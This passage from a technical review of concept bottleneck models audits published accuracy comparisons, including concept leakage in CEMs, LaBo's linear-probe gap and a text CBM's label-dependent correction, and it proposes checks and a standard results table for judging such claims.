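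For each model, they froze the concept scores and trained a new linear probe to predict the species from those scores. They compared the probe's accuracy with that of the model's own label predictor, a probe on scores rounded to 0 or 1 and, for the CEM, a probe on the concept vectors. They did this both for models trained on the usual concept labels, which all photographs of a species share, and for models trained on the original concept labels for each photograph. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over three seeds.

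| Concept labels | Model | Own label predictor | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on concept vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by species | CEM | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 |
| Shared by species | Joint CBM | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | – |
| Per photograph | CEM | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 68.6 |
| Per photograph | Joint CBM | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | – |

With shared labels, the CEM is 7.2 points more accurate than the probe on its scores. Giving the probe the vectors instead recovers about 5.3 of those points, so most of the difference comes from information that the scores don't contain. With labels for each photograph, the difference grows to 15.3 points, and the probe on the vectors recovers all of it. With shared labels, the CEM's 4.3-point lead over the joint CBM almost disappears when both use only their scores.

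The joint CBM's 3.6-point difference needs another explanation, because its label predictor receives only concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues point out that this predictor was trained together with the rest of the network, while the probe was trained afterwards. The two classifiers may have fitted the same scores differently.

Rounding the scores hardly matters when the training labels are shared, since the shared lists of zeros and ones already identify the species. When each photograph has its own labels, rounding lowers the accuracy of the CEM's probe by 13.5 points and the joint CBM's by 5.1, which suggests that the exact scores contain additional class information.

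Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the human annotations, without any images, to estimate how much the concepts could explain. The best one reached 37.5% accuracy when it received the annotations for each photograph. With shared labels, the models reach about 70%, which is almost twice that but well below the 100% that those labels would allow.

They then looked for the source of the extra information by using BagNets, networks that restrict each feature to one small patch of the image, 33, 17 or 9 pixels wide. The next table gives the accuracy of the concept scores and of a linear probe on those scores. All models in the table trained on shared labels, with a separate set of features for each concept.

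| Backbone | Training | Concept accuracy (%) | Probe on scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Concepts only | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| BagNet-33 | Concepts only | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| BagNet-17 | Concepts only | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| BagNet-9 | Concepts only | 76.2 | 15.9 |
| BagNet-33 | Concepts and species jointly | 70.6 | 55.0 |

The ResNet-50's concept scores predict the species with 72% accuracy, even though the network never trained on species labels in this experiment. It probably learned the species indirectly from the shared concept labels. When each feature depends on a small patch of the image, the network has fewer ways to recognise the whole bird, and much of the class information disappears.

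With BagNet-33, joint training brings the probe's accuracy back up from 43% to 55%, but concept accuracy falls from 90.4% to 70.6%. This pattern would be expected if the label loss caused species information to leak into the concept scores. Koh and colleagues' joint model, which sees the whole bird, showed no such loss of concept accuracy.

Concept accuracy can also stay almost the same when a model loses most of its class information. In a weaker CBM, with 39.8% task accuracy, Saralajew and colleagues separated each concept score into the lengths of two vectors and the angle between them. The lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the scores. When the researchers trained a version that could use only the angle, concept accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%, but task accuracy fell to 3.4%.

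Even a score from a small patch can depend on the wrong part of the bird. When BagNet-33 was trained on shared labels, the highest score for a head attribute fell close to the head in 80% of cases, but the highest score for a body attribute fell close to the body in only 18%. The network often used the head as evidence for wings, bodies and tails, because the head identifies the species and the species determines all the labels. Training on the labels for each photograph instead raised the body figure to 46% and lowered the head figure to 59%.

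Blurring the relevant part of the photograph lowered the CEM's concept scores by an average of just 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than blurring a random area did. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of the tests, and a user watching the scores would see almost no reason for the change.

The audit is limited to a single dataset, and the 37.5% comes from noisy records by one annotator per photograph, so Saralajew and colleagues treat it as the middle of a range rather than a ceiling. An image network may also detect shades of colour and shape that yes-or-no records leave out. Switching from a ResNet to a BagNet can change more than the patch size, so the drop from 72% to 43% only imprecisely measures the information from outside the patch. The 43% and 37.5% also agree only loosely, and the same BagNet-33 model supports only 25% when trained on labels for each photograph.

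Accuracy higher than the concept annotations alone can support isn't necessarily a fault. Saralajew and colleagues accept Espinosa Zarlenga's defence of leakage when the concept set is incomplete, and they describe CUB's concepts as incomplete. They object to attributing accuracy to the concepts before anyone knows where it comes from.

Whether CUB's concepts are incomplete depends on which labels are used. The shared lists are complete, but they describe the typical bird rather than the one in the photograph. The annotations for single photographs are far from complete. To defend the extra accuracy as benign, an author would have to show that predictions improve when a user enters what is visible in the photograph. Saralajew and colleagues did not test corrections. The CEM's scores changed little when parts were blurred, which is a reason to doubt that such corrections would work as users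 expect, because the label predictor may have learned to treat "curved beak" as a sign of the species rather than a description of the beak.

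## Which published comparisons can be trusted

Researchers use accuracy tables to support three different claims. The first is about how much accuracy a model loses by predicting the label from concepts alone. The second is that one CBM method is better than others. The third is that a model reasons through its concepts, so that its predictions depend on what the concept names mean. A table can be good evidence for one of these claims without supporting another.

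### Eight checks in order

1. Identify the claim, and confirm that the model is a CBM. If its label predictor receives anything besides concept scores, its accuracy can't show the cost of a bottleneck.
2. Find the black-box baseline. For a claim about cost, it should be free to use all the backbone's features and should have trained on the same labels, including any concept labels. Having only a sparse probe as the baseline voids the claim. A black box without concept labels usually just widens the uncertainty, by 1.3 points in the case of Koh and colleagues' birds.
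3. Look up both backbones, down to the checkpoint. A mismatch voids claims about cost and ranking, because the encoder often affects accuracy more than the bottleneck does.
4. Find the training scheme and, for a joint model, the value of λ and the rule for choosing it. Without them, a small gap may only mean that the author chose a small λ, and the claim that the named concepts are enough for the task is void.
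5. Compare the search effort. Unequal tuning typically widens the uncertainty by a point or two. A large difference in training length can void the claim, since longer training raised one bird CBM's accuracy by almost nine points.
6. Check who produced each figure. A figure copied from another paper widens the uncertainty if it belongs to the same checkpoint, and voids the comparison if it belongs to a different encoder.
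7. Look for the spread over seeds and the number of test images. If they are missing, only leads of well under a point are in serious doubt.
8. Look for a random-concept control, a version of the CBM with meaningless concepts on the same backbone. Without this or an equally strict test, high accuracy can't show that a model reasons through its concepts. Claims about cost and ranking can survive without it.

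When a comparison fails several checks, a rough sum shows whether its claim still holds. Let g be the reported gap and u₁, u₂ and so on the largest plausible effects of the failures. A matched comparison would then give a gap between g − (u₁ + u₂ + …) and g + (u₁ + u₂ + …). Suppose a paper reports that a bottleneck is 4 points less accurate than a black box, but only the black box was tuned, which could change the gap by 2 points, and each model was run once, which could change it by 1. The range is 1 to 7 points, so the bottleneck still lowers accuracy. If the models also had different encoders, which could change the gap by 10 points, the range would be −9 to 17, and the comparison wouldn't show which model is more accurate.

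A claim that fails the check on the model's design or the check on random concepts can't be trusted even with such a margin, because the experiment measured something other than what was claimed.

### LaBo against a linear probe

Yang and colleagues' comparison of LaBo with a linear probe passes nearly every check for measuring how much accuracy the bottleneck loses. Both models use the same frozen CLIP ViT-L/14, and the probe has no limit on its weights. Yang and colleagues ran and tuned both models themselves. For the probe, they searched for the best penalty on large weights, starting from seven values and then halving the interval eight times. Fitting the probe is a convex problem with a single best solution for each penalty, so more tuning could hardly have improved the probe. For LaBo, they tuned the learning rate, the batch size and the rule for selecting concepts.

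The table gives average accuracy in percent over the 11 datasets, and the gap in percentage points.

| Training images per class | Linear probe | LaBo | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.69 | 63.35 | −11.66 |
| 2 | 65.13 | 68.10 | −2.97 |
| 4 | 72.33 | 72.08 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 77.38 | 76.19 | 1.19 |
| 16 | 81.53 | 79.11 | 2.42 |
| All | 87.38 | 85.72 | 1.66 |

LaBo leads by 1.5 points overall, but without the first row, the probe leads by 0.5 points on average. Even with one image per class, the result varies widely between datasets. LaBo leads by 28.6 points on CIFAR-10 but trails by 6.0 on flowers, where Yang and colleagues found that GPT-3's knowledge was largely non-visual.

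"One image per class" also understates how many labelled images the researchers used. For CUB, they trained on 200 photographs but chose the settings using 2,000 labelled validation photographs. They did this for both models, so the comparison is still reasonably fair, but someone with only 200 labelled photographs would probably get lower accuracy from either model.

With all the training data, the probe is more accurate than LaBo on ten of the eleven datasets. The results don't include a spread over repeated runs, but if each model were equally likely to win on each dataset, one of them would win at least ten only about 1% of the time. He et al. also found nearly the same average gap on ten of the datasets. LaBo leads only on ImageNet, by 0.07 points. Yang et al. tuned on the same ImageNet validation images they used to report accuracy, so this lead is little evidence that LaBo is more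 accurate there.

As in the comparison with PCBM-ReD, part of the gap may come from CLIP's projection, because the probe uses features taken before it. The comparison is still good evidence that LaBo loses a point or two of accuracy with full data.

The evidence for LaBo's rank among CBMs is weaker. Yang and colleagues ran LaBo on each competitor's encoder. On CLIP's ResNet-50, LaBo reached 87.9% on CIFAR-10 and 69.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 84.5% and 56.0% for a post-hoc CBM. On CLIP ViT-B/32, it reached 71.8% on CUB, compared with 52.6% for CompDL, a linear layer on CLIP's scores for human-written descriptions. But the methods also differ in where their concepts come from and how many they use, so LaBo's higher accuracy doesn't show that its way of selecting concepts is better.

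LaBo's accuracy is poor evidence that it reasons through its concepts. Its label predictor looks more restrictive than an ordinary linear layer, because a softmax makes each class's weights positive and forces them to add up to one. If t_c is CLIP's text vector for concept c and s_yc is the concept's weight for class y, the class total for an image vector x is

x · v_y, where v_y = Σ_c s_yc t_c.

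In LaBo, each class vector v_y is a weighted average of concept vectors, and the predicted class is the one with the highest total x · v_y, where x is the image vector. Take any linear classifier with class vectors u_y and no intercepts, let m be the plain average of the concept vectors, and set v_y = m + εu_y with ε > 0. Each class total is then x · m + ε(x · u_y), and because the first term is the same for all classes, the predictions match the linear classifier's. If the concept vectors vary in every direction, a small enough ε keeps v_y a weighted average with positive weights. At 50 concepts per class, LaBo has 10,000 concepts for CUB and 50,000 for ImageNet, in a space of 768 dimensions. LaBo can therefore copy such a classifier whatever the concept phrases mean, although training may not find that solution.

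Changing the vocabulary also makes little difference when data are plentiful. On ImageNet with all the training data, LaBo scored between 83.86% and 84.07% with concepts from four sizes of GPT-3, from Wikipedia and from the dictionary WordNet. With one image per class, scores ranged from 43.1% to 51.1%. All six vocabularies describe the right classes, so these results don't show how LaBo would score with random concepts, and the paper doesn't include that control.

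Readers can trust LaBo's accuracy gap without trusting its explanations. Yang and colleagues showed annotators the ten images that CLIP scored highest for each of the most heavily weighted concepts in a sample of classes. On average, the annotators recognised the concept in only 14.1% of the images. When the researchers instead picked concepts at random from GPT-3's suggestions, this figure rose to 22.5%, and accuracy with full data fell by 0.65 points.

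### Concept embedding models and the trade-off

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, claim to go beyond the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability with the CEM, the design that Saralajew and colleagues later audited. For each concept, it computes one vector for "present", another for "absent", and a probability p that the concept is present. The label predictor receives the mixture

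p × (present vector) + (1 − p) × (absent vector).

A CEM computes two vectors for each concept from the image and combines them into one, which can carry more information than the concept score. On CUB each vector has 16 numbers, so the predictor receives 1,792 numbers for 112 concepts. This makes a CEM more like a hybrid than a CBM, and it fails the first check for a claim about how much accuracy a bottleneck loses.

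The comparison is otherwise careful. On the image datasets, all the models use a pretrained ResNet-34. The black box has the same capacity as the CEM but is trained without concept labels. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained every model with five seeds and got the same ranking with a ResNet-18. The table gives accuracies in percent and gaps in percentage points. The CBM is a joint model whose concept scores pass through a sigmoid.

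| Dataset | Black box | CBM | CEM | CBM gap | CEM gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 99.33 | 51.42 | 99.17 | 47.91 | 0.16 |
| Trigonometry | 98.47 | 98.37 | 98.43 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Dot | 97.57 | 48.17 | 97.13 | 49.40 | 0.44 |
| CUB | 73.41 | 72.98 | 77.11 | 0.43 | −3.70 |
| CelebA (faces) | 26.80 | 25.07 | 30.63 | 1.73 | −3.83 |

The largest CBM accuracy gaps are weak evidence about concepts. In XOR, the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is true, so the concepts determine it completely. The CBM fails because its label predictor is a single linear layer, which can't compute that rule, although a predictor with a small hidden layer could.

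In Dot, the label indicates whether two randomly drawn arrows point less than 90 degrees apart. Each concept indicates which side of a fixed line one of the arrows is on. Two arrows on the same side are less than 90 degrees apart 75% of the time, and two on opposite sides 25% of the time. A predictor that uses only the true concepts can therefore be right at most 75% of the time. The CEM reaches 97.13%, so at least 22 points of its accuracy come from information that is not in the concepts.

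On CUB, the CEM's lead over the black box is larger than chance would explain. The CEM's 95% interval is 75.89% to 78.10%, and the black box's is 71.83% to 74.70%. But only the CEM trained on the attribute labels. The black box is also weak, about 9 points below the standard network of Koh and colleagues. All the models shared one learning rate and schedule, and the paper describes no search for settings that suit the black box. According to the appendix, the backbone's last layer has only 16 outputs. If the black box has to distinguish 200 species through those 16 outputs, that could lower its accuracy further.

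A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that the accuracy gain doesn't come from the vectors for named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a CEM and a hybrid with only 28 of the 112 bird attributes. The CEM reached 76.76%, almost the same as with all of them, and the hybrid reached 77.15%. If predictions depended mainly on the named attributes, removing three quarters of them should have lowered accuracy much more. In Espinosa Zarlenga's later work, an independent CBM with 22 attributes reached only 47.61%.

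On the face dataset, unequal supervision causes a different problem. Each of the 256 classes is a combination of eight yes-or-no attributes, and six of those attributes are the concepts. The CEM is therefore trained on most of the attributes that define the classes, while the black box is trained only on class labels that don't show how the classes are related. A multitask black box would be a fairer baseline. The paper's text also gives the CEM's lead as 5 points, but its table shows 3.8.

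Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measure interpretability with a concept alignment score, which groups images by their representation of a concept and checks whether the images in each group have the same label for that concept. A high score on CUB doesn't show that a model uses concepts, because a black box that never trained on them scores 82.1, compared with 80.8 for the ordinary CBM and 86.1 for the CEM. The researchers suspect that the black box scores this high because some attributes occur only in certain species.

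CEMs respond to corrections much better than hybrids, which helps users, and they tolerate a few wrong corrections. The CEM paper suggests that even the vector for the wrong concept value carries information about the label, which would explain this tolerance but is also a sign of leakage. The results show that a CEM can be accurate and correctable, but not that a model can rely on concepts without losing accuracy.

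### A concept bottleneck in a language model

Similar problems occur outside vision. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), who are not the group behind SupCBM, built CBMs that classify text in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. They asked ChatGPT for concepts for each class, which gave 208 to 476 per dataset. A separate model scored each training text's similarity to each concept. The researchers then trained RoBERTa-base, a pretrained language model, and a concept layer on top of it to reproduce those scores, and fitted a sparse linear layer to predict the class.

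Their black box is also a RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned on the class labels, so both models use the same backbone, and in both it is trained on the task. The table shows accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points, before and after a step called automatic concept correction.

| Dataset | Black box | CBM without correction | Gap | CBM with correction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (sentiment) | 94.62 | 90.12 | 4.50 | 94.07 | 0.55 |
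| Yelp (reviews) | 97.78 | 93.12 | 4.66 | 98.06 | −0.28 |
| AG News (topics) | 95.08 | 90.09 | 4.99 | 94.53 | 0.55 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 99.17 | 98.31 | 0.86 | 99.28 | −0.11 |

The average gap falls from 3.75 points to 0.18. On this basis, Sun and colleagues write that their models provide interpretability without losing performance.

The correction, however, uses the class label. For each training text, it sets a concept's target to zero unless ChatGPT listed that concept for the text's true class. Suppose a positive review reads "The plot drags, but the acting is superb", and ChatGPT listed "dull plot" only for negative reviews. The target for "dull plot" becomes zero, although the review complains about the plot.

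After the correction, only concepts from the true class's list can have non-zero targets. A network that reproduces these targets has learned to classify the text, and the final layer only has to detect which class's concepts are active. A fine-tuned RoBERTa would probably do this about as well as it predicts labels directly, even if the concepts had unhelpful names. A control could give each class a list of irrelevant phrases and apply the same correction. If accuracy on SST2 stayed near 94%, the concepts would have little to do with why the gap is small.

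Sun and colleagues also had people rate how well each unit's name fits the texts that activate it most. This can reveal a badly named unit. But the top texts for the "dull plot" unit will mostly be negative reviews with dull plots, so the test would miss the unit's failure on positive reviews.

The table also contradicts the claim in the text that the uncorrected model significantly outperforms a baseline combining two earlier text CBMs. The baseline is more accurate on three of the four datasets, with 92.70% on SST2, 95.34% on Yelp and 98.43% on DBpedia. The uncorrected model leads only on AG News, by 0.37 points. The corrected model leads on all four, but the baseline had concept labels for only 1,000 texts per dataset, because labelling more with a language model was too expensive.

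The uncorrected gap of 3.75 points is the better estimate of how much accuracy these models lose by relying on concepts, because the uncorrected concept targets don't depend on the true class. The corrected model is a good text classifier, but its accuracy isn't evidence that it bases its predictions on its concepts.

### Ten comparisons and three claims

The next table applies the checks to ten papers. The marks refer to each paper's main accuracy comparison, and a dash means those results are inconclusive or not relevant to the claim. The verdicts are based on what the results support, which may differ from the paper's conclusion. For the label-free CBM, for instance, the verdict on accuracy loss is based on the dense baseline, not the sparse one.

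| Comparison | Baseline | Backbone | Scheme and λ | Search effort | Own runs | Spread | Random concepts | Cost | Ranking | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, original CBM | met | met | met | met | met | met | unmet | supported | supported for its own variants | partly supported |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues, post-hoc CBM | met | met | met | – | met | – | unmet | supported, except on CUB | – | unsupported |
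| Oikarinen and colleagues, label-free CBM | met | met | met | – | unmet on CIFAR | met | unmet | supported | – | unsupported on CUB |
| Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, CEM | unmet | met | met | not stated | met | met | unmet | unsupported | partly supported | unsupported |
| Yang and colleagues, LaBo | met | met | met | met | met | unmet | unmet | supported | partly supported | unsupported |
| Srivastava and colleagues, VLG-CBM | – | met | met | – | met | – | met | – | partly supported | partly supported |
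| He and colleagues, V2C-CBM | met | met | met | – | met for probe and LaBo | met | unmet | supported | partly supported | unsupported |
| Tapli and colleagues, CBM-Suite | met | met for probe, unmet for other CBMs | met | – | met for probe, unmet for other CBMs | unmet | met | supported | unsupported | partly supported |
| Stammer and colleagues, AnyBottle | met | met | met | – | met | met | met | supported | partly supported | partly supported |
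| Sun, Yuan and colleagues, SupCBM | unmet | met | – | unmet | not stated | – | – | unsupported | unsupported | partly supported |

VLG-CBM's accuracy lead depends heavily on the method it is compared with. Srivastava and colleagues report leads of up to 51.09 points when each class uses an average of five concepts. That figure matches the lead over LM4CV on CIFAR-100, while the lead over the label-free CBM on the same dataset and backbone is 9.2 points. The ranking of the methods at this five-concept limit is credible, but the largest lead arises mostly because the limit doesn't suit LM4CV's dense final layer.

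By contrast, V2C-CBM's comparison is set up fairly, but its lead is small. He et al. report the spread over three runs for their own model, LaBo and the probe, and take the other methods' figures from earlier papers. V2C-CBM beats LaBo on eight of ten datasets, but by only 0.4 points on average, and it also uses unlabelled images that LaBo doesn't.

The "partly supported" verdicts on reasoning are based on different kinds of evidence. Koh and colleagues' models improve when a user corrects their predicted concepts, although the audit by Saralajew and colleagues gives reason to doubt that accuracy on CUB comes from visible attributes. CBM-Suite and VLG-CBM do better with meaningful concepts than with random ones, but AnyBottle shows a clear advantage only on skin lesions.

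The SupCBM paper removes the most important concepts and measures how quickly accuracy falls. A quick fall suggests that the remaining scores hold little label information. But Srivastava and colleagues point out that the result also depends on how many concepts the model uses, because accuracy reaches its minimum once all the contributing concepts are gone. A sparse model can therefore pass this test even if its few concept scores leak.

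### A results table to fill in

Readers could skip most of this checking if papers published the following table for each dataset. The gaps are measured against a black box trained with class and concept labels. For a CBM that uses frozen features and no human concept labels, the reference can be a dense linear probe instead.

| Model | Backbone checkpoint | Training labels | Scheme and λ | Settings tried | Own run or copied | Task accuracy ± seed spread | Gap to reference ± paired error | Concept AUC | Task accuracy with true concepts | NEC |
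|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box, class labels only | | class | n/a | | | | | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Black box, class and concept labels (reference) | | class, concepts | | | | | 0 | | n/a | n/a |
| Reported CBM | | | | | | | | | | |
| Same CBM, independent training | | | independent | | | | | | | |
| Same CBM, random concepts | | | | | | | | n/a | n/a | |
| Rival CBM on the same backbone | | | | | | | | | | |
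| Fine-tuned black box, if the others are frozen | | | n/a | | | | | n/a | n/a | n/a |

The accuracy gap between the reported CBM and the reference shows how much accuracy the bottleneck loses. The CBM's lead over the rival is a fair test of their ranking if both use the same number of concepts per class and were tuned similarly. If the version with random concepts is about as accurate as the CBM, the CBM's accuracy is not evidence that it reasons through concepts. For a CBM with human labels, an author could build that version by giving each bird species another species' list of attributes.

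Koh and colleagues' bird results would already fill the accuracy column for the first two black boxes, the joint CBM, and the independent CBM. The row for random concepts would be empty.
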